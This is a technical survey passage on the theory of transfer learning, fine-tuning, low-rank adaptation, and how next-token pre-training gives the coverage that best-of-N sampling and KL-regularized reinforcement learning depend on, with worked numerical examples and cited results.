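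A learner that also trains the features can eventually remove the error, but only with target data. Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020) proved this for linear regression and for simple networks with one hidden layer in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*. If the learner knows only that the source and target weights differ by at most some positive distance, no algorithm can guarantee a target error close to the noise level from source data alone, however much it has. When that distance is very small compared with the sampling error, each source example is worth roughly a fixed number of target examples.

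### When transfer beats training from scratch

Frozen features can still be the best option when target data are scarce, even if they leave an error that more data cannot remove. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) calculated exactly when this happens in a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. It can compute only linear functions, but its layers learn features during training.

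In one model of transfer learning, the source and target functions are β_s·x and β_t·x, where the two vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is θ. The inputs have d independent, normally distributed coordinates, and source data are unlimited. If training starts from very small weights, every hidden feature of the source network ends up as a multiple of β_s·x, so the network loses all other directions in the input.

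With n target examples and label noise of variance σ², the expected error with frozen features is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

The first part is permanent, like the 0.64 in the earlier example. Let γ = n/d be the number of target examples per input coordinate. The error of a network trained from scratch is (1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) when it is above 1. Fine-tuning all the layers changes the from-scratch error by (1 − γ)(1 − 2cos θ) when γ is below 1, and has no effect on it when γ is above 1. The formulas give these errors for d = 1,000, σ = 0.2 and cos θ = 0.6:

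| Target examples | From scratch | Frozen features | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

In this example, frozen features are more accurate than training from scratch up to about 385 target examples, and again between about 935 and 1,060. Training from scratch is more accurate at all other sample sizes. The second advantage for frozen features arises because a network trained from scratch without regularization becomes extremely inaccurate when it has about as many examples as input coordinates, so almost any alternative is better. The features don't need to be useful for this to happen, and it occurs even when source and target are at right angles. The advantage disappeared in simulations where Tahir and colleagues regularized the from-scratch network.

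When there are fewer target examples than input coordinates, fine-tuning all the layers helps if θ is below 60 degrees and hurts if it is above. When there are more examples than coordinates, the target data determine the whole solution, so the source model has no effect.

Tahir and colleagues also proved that the distance between two datasets need not predict transfer. In their setting, the KL divergence between source and target is the average squared difference between the two functions, divided by 2σ². Suppose σ = 0.2 and the target function is 10 times the source function. The divergence is about 1,000, yet a new head only has to multiply the source's output by 10. If the target is instead orthogonal to the source, the divergence is only 25, but the frozen features are useless. The paper states the same result for the Dudley metric, but this can't be right as stated, because the theorem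 has distances growing without limit and the Dudley metric never exceeds 2. Divergences between input distributions, as in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, don't predict transfer here either, because source and target have identical inputs.

Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-layer ReLU networks. They built a target function from 100 hidden units and a source function from a subset of them, then froze the features learned on the source. The permanent error grew with the number of units missing from the source. It also predicted fairly well how much target data training from scratch needed to outperform transfer, especially when that amount was large. They also eliminated negative transfer by limiting how far the network specialized its features to the source task, which suggests that a source model can be too well adapted to its own task.

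### Training the source model with transfer in mind

Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, studied this possibility in linear regression. The source model is a ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on weight size. The target model minimizes squared error plus a penalty on distance from the source weights (L2-SP). Hedges asked what strength of source penalty gives the lowest target error.

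The best penalty for training a source model to transfer depends on the alignment ρ = (w₀·w₁)/‖w₀‖², where w₀ and w₁ are the true source and target weights. The multiple of w₀ that makes the best starting point for the target is ρw₀. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the source weights are too large for the target, so it helps to shrink them with a stronger penalty than is best for the source task. If ρ is above 1, a weaker penalty is better. The same penalty is best for both tasks only when ρ is 1. Hedges proved this for inputs with equal variance in every direction, in the limit of many inputs and with fewer source examples than inputs. In simulations, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best penalty for the source at ρ = 0.8, and about 0.7 times at ρ = 1.2.

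Hedges then trained small neural networks with different amounts of weight decay, which also penalizes large weights, and transferred them to new classes:

| Dataset | Best weight decay for source | Best weight decay for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | about 0.00001 | about 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | about 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | about 0.00001 | about 0.001 |

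The largest value Hedges tried was 0.01, so the best value for the two image datasets may be higher. All three results agree with the prediction for ρ below 1, but he didn't measure the alignment of these tasks. No network showed the reverse effect.

The condition for transfer to help is similar to the 60-degree rule. Hedges also gets cos θ > ½ when the weights have unit length and the source labels have no noise, and noise in those labels raises the threshold. The condition doesn't depend on the amount of target data, provided there are fewer target examples than inputs. The target data can override the source weights in the directions the data cover, so the source matters only in the remaining directions. Frozen features are different because the target data can't override them.

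*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) identifies a setting where the best source penalty doesn't depend on the target, which matters to a developer who trains one model for many uses. The source and target share true weights but have different input distributions. The variance of the k-th input coordinate falls as k^(−a) in the source and k^(−b) in the target, with b greater than a + 1. The target learner sees the trained source model but not the source data.

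Over a certain range of sample sizes, this two-step method's error falls as fast as that of the best possible method using both datasets, and faster than either dataset alone allows. One example has a = 2, b = 6, a million target examples, about 31,600 source examples and weights like those in the researchers' simulations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is about 5 in a million from target data alone, 32 in a million from source data alone and 2 in a million from the two-step method. The source penalty that achieves this depends only on the source. The researchers proved the rate for the error itself when the target learner makes a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, but for ridge regression they proved it for a formula that closely approximates the error.

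This doesn't contradict Hedges. When source and target share the same weights, ρ is 1, and Hedges also finds that the best penalty for the source is the best for transfer. Shabanzadeh and colleagues also consider only how fast the error falls, so a penalty can be optimal in their sense and still be off by a constant factor. Their result has limited practical use because the range in question has fewer source examples than target examples, whereas pre-training usually has far more source data.

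Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, study the more common case, where source data is abundant. They show that for a large class of problems, on the order of N² source examples are enough to match N target examples, so around a million source examples would be enough to match 1,000 target examples. Fine-tuning on even a few target examples can greatly reduce the source data required.

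Evidence from language models is thinner. Shabanzadeh and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on educational web text and fine-tuned it on Python code. When they made one pass over the code and grew the source dataset along with the target dataset, the loss could fall faster than with either dataset alone. The advantage shrank with several passes. They also cite work by Han and others that fits Hedges's prediction, in which stronger weight decay during pre-training improved a language model's later performance even when it made the pre-training loss worse.

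### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning all the layers can repair features that don't quite fit the target, but it can also spoil good ones. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, adapted pre-trained image models to six datasets. They tested each adapted model on new images like those it was fine-tuned on (in-distribution) and on images that differed from them (out-of-distribution). For example, they fine-tuned a model on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object.

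| Accuracy (%) | In-distribution, average | Out-of-distribution, average | Sketches to other images | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Head first, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Training only the head was better on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to reproduce the original datasets as closely as possible.

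A two-input network shows how the damage happens. Suppose it computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head, and the true function is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pre-training has produced a perfect feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the correct head is v = 2. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is zero.

Training only the head gives v = 2, which is correct for every input. Suppose instead that training starts from v = 0 and adjusts all three weights. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, so b₂ stays at 1. With very small training steps, v and b₁ grow until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The network then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early doesn't help, because v never exceeds 1.25 during training.

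Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pre-trained features are good enough and the test inputs vary in directions missing from the fine-tuning data, the error on those inputs stays above a positive bound throughout training. This happens because the initial head is poor, so the features change while the head is still being learned. Training the head first prevents this. In the example, fine-tuning would then start from v = 2 with no error on the fine-tuning data, so nothing would change. The proof that this remedy works covers only perfect features, but the accuracies in the table suggest that it works more widely.

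Their measurements inside real networks partly support the explanation. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign but is small, whereas in the linear model the features don't move at all in the missing directions. Training the head first reduced the movement by a factor of 10 to 100, which is more convincing evidence. As predicted, early stopping failed. Fine-tuning all layers averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training only the head, even when the researchers used the out-of-distribution test images to choose the stopping point.

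The advantage of leaving features unchanged depends on their quality. With features from an older pre-training method, fine-tuning all the layers could work better out-of-distribution as well as in-distribution. Tahir and colleagues later calculated that the starting point stops mattering once the target data cover every input direction. The problem is therefore most serious when the fine-tuning data are narrow and later inputs are not. Language models usually keep their pre-trained output layer during fine-tuning, so they avoid starting with a poor one, although narrow data can still change some features and not others. Reward models are more at risk because developers usually give them a new output layer that produces a single score.

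### What a low-rank update can represent

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between freezing a layer and retraining it. It keeps each D × D weight matrix W fixed and adds a trainable matrix BA, where B has size D × R and A has size R × D. The rank R limits how many independent directions the update can change. With D = 4,096 and R = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters per matrix instead of 16.8 million.

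In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) asked how large the adapter rank R must be for an adapted network to match a given target network. They start with a linear network of L layers. Let E be the target matrix minus the product of the frozen matrices. Each adapter can change this product by a matrix of rank at most R, so L adapters can change it by a matrix of rank at most RL. Under a mild condition on the matrices, the smallest possible error is the (RL + 1)-th largest singular value of E. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions.) The match is exact once RL is at least the rank of E.

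For ReLU networks, they assign M frozen layers to each target layer, where M is the depth of the frozen network divided by the depth of the target, rounded down. LoRA can match the target exactly if, for every target layer i,

R ≥ rank(Wᵢ − product of the M frozen matrices assigned to layer i) / M

Here Wᵢ is the target's weight matrix, and training can also change the bias terms. Suppose both networks have width 1,000, the frozen one has 20 layers and the target has two. Then M = 10, and a rank of 100 is always enough under the same kind of condition. If the differences have rank 30, a rank of 3 is enough. For transformers, the architecture of most language models, Zeng and Lee show that a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the model's internal vectors) is enough to match another model of the same size. They leave out skip connections, which real transformers have. With an embedding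 size of 4,096, this means a rank of 2,048. Practitioners often use ranks below 100, so the theorem doesn't explain why such small ranks work, unless the target is already close to the frozen model.

The result for ReLU networks also holds when the frozen network has random weights. In the example with width 1,000, the adapters contain 4 million trainable numbers, twice as many as the target's own weight matrices, so they can build the target without useful features from the source. Training only the later layers is less powerful. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer is random and frozen, no setting of the other layers can match even a one-layer target.

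The theorem proves that suitable adapters exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In small experiments with D = 16 and two frozen layers for each target layer, the error fell almost to zero at R = 8, as predicted, and pre-trained networks needed a lower rank than random ones. In ReLU networks with small R, gradient training found better adapters than those Zeng and Lee constructed for their proof. Other experiments led them to suggest that current LoRA training algorithms might be suboptimal.

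Zeng and Lee cite experiments in which LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. They also cite a proof that the two methods are approximately equivalent in the lazy regime, where training changes the weights so little that the features stay nearly the same. Neither result implies that a small LoRA rank is enough when the target requires new features.

Full fine-tuning can miss the target even when the network can represent it. In the two-input example, the network can represent the target, 2x₁ + 2x₂, and starts with the right feature, but training all the weights leads to 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. Both functions fit every fine-tuning example, so fitting the data doesn't guarantee finding the target. Training only the head restricts the network to fewer functions, only one of which fits the data, so it finds the target.

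## How next-token prediction produces coverage

Repeated sampling from a language model works if the model gives good responses enough probability for one to appear within a practical number of samples. This is a weaker requirement than matching the target distribution closely. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues prove that a model trained by next-token prediction can meet this requirement even when it matches its data poorly by the usual measure.

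### The tail and the mean of the same ratio

Let π_D be the distribution that produced the training data and π̂ the trained model. The coverage profile at N is

Cov_N(π_D‖π̂) = probability that π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from π_D. A profile of 0.03 at N = 100 means that 3% of responses in the data are at least 100 times less likely under the model. The profile describes the tail of the log ratio's distribution, and the KL divergence is its mean. Cross-entropy, the usual pre-training loss, equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data, so it ranks models in the same order as KL.

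A model can have a lower mean log loss than another but a worse tail. Suppose a diluted model gives every response in the data one twentieth of its true probability and assigns the rest to nonsense, while a patchy model gives 10% of the responses one millionth of their true probability and the others slightly too much.

| | Diluted model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.0 | 1.3 |
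| Coverage profile at N = 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 0 | 0.1 |

The patchy model has the lower cross-entropy, and it is much better for someone who takes a single sample. But suppose only the responses it almost never produces earn a reward. A batch of 1,000 samples from the diluted model includes at least one of them 99% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the patchy model. The coverage profile has N as a parameter because which model is better depends on the number of samples.

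In practice, training can drift towards the patchy kind of model. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that when a model was fine-tuned with cross-entropy on MATH, a set of competition problems, its pass@k for large k got worse over successive passes through the data. The model had become very confident in its answers, including some wrong ones. When a model is confident in a wrong answer, more samples rarely help because they tend to repeat the same mistake. In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, the KL divergence kept falling during training while the coverage profile eventually got worse.

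### Why best-of-N depends on the profile

Let π_T be any policy that does well on a task with rewards between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues show that if the profile Cov_M(π_T‖π̂) is at most ½, then best-of-N with N ≥ 2M log(1/ε) samples earns an average reward within Cov_M(π_T‖π̂) + ε of π_T's. For example, if the profile is 3% at M = 100, then 922 samples bring the average reward within 4 percentage points of π_T's, taking ε = 0.01. Each covered response is at least a hundredth as likely under the model as under π_T, and several hundred samples make up for the difference.

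They also prove a converse, that for any model and any N of at least 2, there is a reward for which best-of-N falls short of π_T by at least half of Cov_2N(π_T‖π̂). This reward is 1 for exactly those responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under π_T. N samples from the model then include a rewarded response at most half as often as a single draw from π_T does. A good profile is therefore necessary in the worst case, but a particular task may not need one. For example, best-of-N can succeed with a poor profile if the responses to which the model gives too little probability are just unusual wordings of an answer it often produces.

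Both results assume that best-of-N selects by the true reward. With an imperfect reward model, drawing more samples also raises the chance of including a bad response that the model scores too highly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases where, even with good coverage, the shortfall is at least proportional to √N times the reward model's error.

Pre-training fits the model to its data and not to any particular task, so a further step is needed to get from one to the other. For any threshold M between 2 and N/2,

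Cov_N(π_T‖π̂) ≤ M × Cov_{N/M}(π_D‖π̂) + Cov_M(π_T‖π_D)

Suppose the data give a correct response to each prompt 10% of the time, and let π_T be the data distribution restricted to correct responses. Each correct response is then exactly 10 times as likely under π_T as in the data. With M = 10, the last term is zero if we count only ratios above 10. If the model's profile relative to the data is e at N/10, its profile relative to π_T is at most 10e at N, and best-of-N has an error of about 10e. The bound includes a factor of 10 because the responses to which the model gives too little probability may all be correct. For example, if the profile relative to the data is 1% at 100, the profile relative to π_T is at most 10% at 1,000.

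### Why KL gives a poor guarantee for long responses

The simplest way to guarantee a good profile is to show that the KL divergence is small. For N greater than e,

Cov_N(π_D‖π̂) ≤ KL(π_D‖π̂) / log(N/e)

Each neglected response has a log ratio of at least log N, so there can't be many of them if the average log ratio is small. Dividing N by e allows for responses with negative log ratios, which lower the average. With a KL divergence of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and N = 1,000, the profile is at most 2/5.9, or about 0.34. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires N = e²¹, or about 1.3 billion. Chen and colleagues describe pairs of distributions that almost reach the bound, so no bound that holds for all distributions can be much better.

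The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, given the text before them. Even an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound at N = 1,000 is then 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take e¹⁰¹ samples, a 44-digit number.

More careful training can't always keep the total small. Chen and colleagues construct a class of language models with a single adjustable parameter. For any learner that outputs a member of this class, there is a data distribution in the class for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter, where H is the response length in tokens and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 tokens and 1,000 examples, this lower bound is 2.5 nats.

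In the earlier example with two possible responses, the KL divergence can be large even when coverage is good. If the 1,000 training examples contain no 1s, the fitted model gives response 1 a probability of zero instead of 0.001, and the KL divergence is infinite. But response 1 makes up only 0.1% of the data distribution, so the coverage profile is 0.001 for every N. With 10,000 examples, the fitted probability is at least half the true one about 97% of the time, and when it is, the profile is zero for every N above 2. In general, a response either appears in the training data often enough for its probability to be estimated roughly, or is absent because it is rare. Chen and colleagues call the total probability of the absent responses the missing mass.

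This is consistent with the earlier point that best-of-N fails if response 1 is the only one that earns a reward. A policy that always gives response 1 makes it 1,000 times as likely as it is in the data, so the chaining inequality multiplies the profile of 0.001 by 1,000. The resulting bound of 1 guarantees nothing. Missing mass is harmless only for tasks whose good responses are reasonably common in the data.

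### The main theorem

The theorem covers any class of models that contains π_D. Its bound depends on the size of the class, measured by counting models up to a tolerance. Let K(α) be the smallest number of representative models such that every model in the class has a representative whose log-probabilities differ from its own by at most α, for every prompt and response. The learner picks the model that makes the n training examples most likely. For N ≥ 8 and any ε > 0, ignoring constant factors, its profile is at most

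(1/log N) × [log K(ε)/n + ε] + [log K(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is a small fixed constant.

The first part, the fine-grained term, counts models at a small tolerance ε, as in standard bounds on the KL divergence, but divides the result by log N. Raising N from 1,000 to a million halves this term. The second part, the coarse-grained term, accounts for missing mass. Its tolerance is c log N, so two models count as the same if their probabilities never differ by more than a factor of N^c. As N grows, more models count as the same and the total falls. Neither term includes the response length explicitly, although K can depend on it.

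Coverage improves with data faster than cross-entropy does, which Chen and colleagues call the coverage principle. Older results on maximum likelihood also imply bounds on the coverage profile, but one kind doesn't improve as N increases, and another includes a factor that can grow in proportion to response length. The new theorem avoids both problems. For some classes, each of its terms is unavoidable if the learner uses maximum likelihood.

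The effect is clearest in the simplified language model with fixed features. When it has few features, the bound on the profile depends on response length only through logarithms. Increasing the length from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds about 2.3 to each logarithm, whereas the lower bound on KL in the one-parameter example grows tenfold.

With an unlimited number of features, response length can matter more. The expected profile is then at most of order

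√[σ²/(n log N)] + B²/n

where B limits the size of the feature vectors. The quantity σ² is what Chen and colleagues call the inherent variance. It adds up, over the whole response, how much the features vary with the choice of the next token. Most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain given what precedes them and contribute little, so σ² works as an effective length that counts mainly the tokens where the response could go several ways. With a million examples and N = 1,000, the first term is about 0.002 if σ² is 20 and 0.012 if it is 1,000. If every token is uncertain, σ² grows with length, and in the worst case the learner needs at least as many examples as there are tokens in a response.

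### How the proof works

The proof shows that a model with a bad profile almost never has the highest likelihood. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and a model has a profile of 5% at N = 1,000. The model will then give about 500 of the examples a probability at least 1,000 times too low. Each of these lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least log 1,000, or about 6.9, compared with the true distribution, so together they lower it by at least about 3,450.

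To be chosen, the model must make up this loss on the other 9,500 examples. That is very hard because its probabilities add up to 1, so it can't consistently give real data more probability than the true distribution does. For a single model fixed in advance, the chance of gaining 3,450 on those examples is below e^(−2,900).

In a larger model class, it is more likely that some model with a bad coverage profile will fit the sample well by chance. Few of the responses it neglects may appear in the sample, which the coarse-grained term accounts for. Or it may fit the remaining examples unusually well, which the fine-grained term accounts for. The fine-grained term is divided by log N because each neglected example adds at least log N to the model's log loss, so the same amount of lucky fit offsets fewer neglected examples when N is large.

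The coverage bound doesn't depend on response length because the argument only needs a minimum loss for each example to which the model assigns far too little probability. A bound on the KL divergence would also need a maximum loss, which can grow with every extra token. The argument also relies on realizability, meaning that the true distribution is among the candidate models. Without it, the chosen model could assign the training data a lower likelihood than the true distribution does.

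### Training and choosing models for coverage

The theorem assumes that training finds the most likely model in the class. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. Chen and colleagues analyse a single pass over the data in the model with fixed features. They construct a case where the inherent variance is small, but the profile at every step is still at least of order H/(T log N), up to a constant limit, where T is the number of steps. Some prompts in this case produce gradients that grow with response length, so training is unstable unless the step size is small. Other prompts produce small gradients, so the model learns them very slowly at that step size.

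Gradient normalization removes this dependence on length. It averages the gradient over a batch and divides the average by its magnitude plus a small constant, so no batch can cause a very large step. The batches have to be fairly large because normalizing introduces a bias that averaging reduces. Guaranteeing a very small profile requires more data with this method than with maximum likelihood. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, also rescales gradients, though separately for each weight. Chen and colleagues suspect it has a similar benefit but haven't proved it.

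If the training data come from a teacher model whose next-token probabilities are available, a different rule works better. The learner stops using a response's tokens once the KL divergence between teacher and student, accumulated over the response, reaches log N. With this rule, gradient descent matches the guarantee for maximum likelihood.

Another method keeps training the model while it generates a response. After sampling each token, it takes a gradient step that makes that token more likely, then restores the original weights once the response is complete. Combined with training that updates after every token, this removes the dependence on length from the KL divergence as well as from the profile. The H/(4n) limit does not apply because the resulting distribution is outside the original class. The method needs a weight update for every token generated, which would take a lot of computation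 in a large model.

Developers can also improve coverage by choosing a different checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. They usually choose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data, but Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares checkpoints in pairs. In each comparison, a checkpoint's result is the share of held-out examples to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. Its score is its highest result across all comparisons, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins. In a tournament at N = 100 between the diluted and patchy models, the patchy model scores 10% because the diluted model gives the neglected responses 50,000 times as much probability. The diluted model scores zero because the patchy model never gives a response more than about 22 times as much. The tournament therefore picks the diluted model, even though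 the patchy model has the lower cross-entropy.

The guarantee doesn't require any candidate to match the data distribution. With N = 1,000, for example, the winner's profile at 10,000 is at most of order

(best candidate's profile at 10) + 1/100 + log(number of candidates/δ)/n

The comparison is somewhat loose because it uses the winner's profile at 10,000 but the best candidate's at 10. A more complicated version removes the 1/100 by also sampling from the candidates, but it requires one candidate whose probability for every response is within a fixed factor of the true probability.

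Malladi and colleagues tested a practical method, TailSFT, on OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter open model. TailSFT records the loss on every fine-tuning example before training starts. In each batch, it skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since then and trains on the rest. Compared with standard fine-tuning, it raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 pairings of a training dataset with a maths or coding benchmark, while changes in pass@1 were mixed. The largest gain in pass@16 was from 24% to 41%, on a test of predicting a program's output. Pass@1 on that test also rose, from 4% to 13%, so better coverage of rare responses may not fully explain the gain.

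They then ran the same reinforcement learning from both kinds of checkpoint. These are the pass@1 scores on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems:

| Fine-tuning data | Standard, before RL | TailSFT, before RL | Standard, after RL | TailSFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 53.0% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder | 55.4% | 54.6% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3% | 55.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

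In all three cases, the checkpoint that was worse at first became the better model. TailSFT also scored higher after reinforcement learning in two comparisons on maths problems, by 1.2 and 2.6 points. The reinforcement learning used only four samples per prompt, so how easy it is to find correct responses should matter a lot. All the results come from one base model.

### When the assumptions fail

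Realizability is unlikely to hold exactly for text from the internet. When it fails, maximum likelihood can choose a model with poor coverage even though a much better one is available. Chen and colleagues prove this with a class of two models, and the following numbers illustrate their argument. Suppose 99% of prompts are common, 1% are rare, and the correct distribution for both gives heads and tails equal probability. The first model gives heads a probability of 0.3 on common prompts and is exactly right on rare ones. The second is exactly right on common prompts but gives heads a probability of one in two million on rare ones. Their KL divergences are about 0.086 and 0.066, so with enough data maximum likelihood picks the second model. That model gives 0.5% of responses a probability a million times too low, while the first model's probabilities are never more than 1.7 times too low.

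For some model classes, maximum likelihood is much less sensitive to misspecification. If the possible parameters form a convex set and each response's probability is a concave function of them, the fitted model's coverage profile is close to the profile of the class's best approximation to the data, measured at a smaller N. A mixture of fixed models with adjustable weights meets both conditions. If realizability also holds, the fine-grained term falls almost as fast as 1/N instead of 1/log N. Neural networks generally don't satisfy these conditions.

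The tournament works without realizability, but it compares every pair of candidates, so it suits a handful of checkpoints but not all possible settings of a network's weights. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that without realizability, the error of next-token prediction can exceed that of the best model in the class by a factor that grows with response length, and that efficient algorithms have little hope of improving on this substantially in the worst case.

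Even when the theorem applies, developers can't check the profile it bounds for human text, because they don't know the true probability π_D(y | x) of a passage. They can check it when the data comes from a teacher model that supplies its own probabilities. Pass@16 is only a partial substitute, because it measures success on one set of tasks, not coverage of all the data. Counting representative models also gives very pessimistic bounds for large networks, so the theorem is better evidence about how coverage depends on N and response length than about the profile of any particular model. The results on gradient descent and test-time training apply even more narrowly, because they assume fixed features, whereas pre-training learns them.

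Chen and colleagues also assume that prompts have the same distribution in pre-training and post-training. Relaxing this assumption adds a factor for the mismatch, much like the density ratio in the change-of-measure bound. Their definition of coverage is strict because it concerns whole responses, so a model that reaches the right answer by different reasoning from the data can have a poor coverage profile and still do well. For tasks where only the answer matters, they suggest applying the definition to the answer's total probability over all lines of reasoning.

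The theory assumes that the pre-training data contain good responses to the task. If only one in a million of the data's responses to a prompt is correct, the chaining step multiplies the profile by a million, and even excellent pre-training guarantees little. The proof that coverage is necessary applies only to best-of-N. Reinforcement learning changes the model between samples, so success on easy prompts can make correct responses to harder ones more likely, and Chen and colleagues leave open how little coverage it needs.

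## What post-training costs when coverage is poor

How much coverage post-training needs depends mainly on whether the feedback is a reward only for the finished answer, a check on each step, or the correct response itself.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual goal of reinforcement learning, average reward minus a KL penalty, can be written as

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

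The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt x, consider the policy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives, for a single prompt,

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. The penalty preserves some of the base model's variety. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the responses with the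 highest reward, even if there is only one.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of correct answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,026, before normalizing. If the base model is correct with probability p, the best policy is correct with probability 22,026p / (22,026p + 1 − p).

| Base model's probability of a correct answer | Under the best policy, β = 0.1 | Under the best policy, β = 0.04 | Average draws to first success |
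|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.96 | over 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00002 | 0.99 | 1 billion |

With β = 0.1, a learner that solved the second problem perfectly would still almost never answer correctly. Weakening the penalty fixes this, but the learner still needs a billion draws on average to sample its first correct answer. Korbak and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms, between choosing the wrong target distribution and choosing the right one but failing to approximate it.

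### Few reward labels, many samples

The coverage coefficient is the largest value of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is at most e^(1/β). In the example with β = 0.1 and one correct response, it is about 957 when the base probability is 0.001 and about 22,000 when that probability is 10⁻⁹. The second figure is far below a billion because even the best policy hardly ever gives the correct answer, so a learner can come close to that policy without finding the answer. With β = 0.04 and a base probability of 10⁻⁹, the coefficient rises to about 986 million.

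Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count reward labels separately from the responses the learner samples from a model. A label may require a human judge or a slow proof checker, while the number of sampled responses sets a minimum running time. They study policies proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β), where φ is a list of d features and the learner adjusts only θ. The best policy belongs to this class if, for example, the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

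Poor coverage need not increase the number of labels. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, one of which occurs in only one response in a million. Without noise, ten well-chosen comparisons between responses are enough to determine all ten weights. But the learner must draw about a million responses before it has an example of the rare feature to label. An earlier algorithm, XPO, seeks out informative responses and needs on the order of d²/ε² labels for an error of ε, whatever the coverage. However, nobody knew how to run its optimization step quickly. Simpler methods sample from the current model and label the results. In the worst case, the number of labels they need is about equal to the coverage coefficient.

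Foster and colleagues prove that the sampling cost is unavoidable in their setting. Unless an algorithm labels at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is at least of order

min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2))

where C is the coverage coefficient. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, the last two terms are both about 72 billion, so C determines the bound unless it is even larger. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The learner may sample from any policy in the class, but the hidden response is likely only under policies whose θ is very close to the true value. The learner can guess values of θ, which takes a number of tries exponential in d, or it can draw from the base model until the response turns up.

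Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few labels and has a sampling cost that grows polynomially with C. It works in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and compares their features. It requests rewards only when the difference between the two responses points in a direction that earlier labelled pairs do not cover well. The number of labelled pairs has a limit that depends on d and the required precision, so the algorithm can draw millions of pairs without paying for more labels.
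2. It fits a reward model to the labels, samples from the base model reweighted by the estimated reward, labels the results and refits. In directions where the estimate is still unreliable, it sets the estimated reward to zero.

The second phase reweights the base model's responses by rejection sampling. The algorithm draws a response from the base model and accepts it with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β). Ignoring the estimated reward in uncertain directions keeps the acceptance rate from becoming very low. Each accepted response takes about C draws, both during training and when using the final policy, so poor coverage means that both require more computation.

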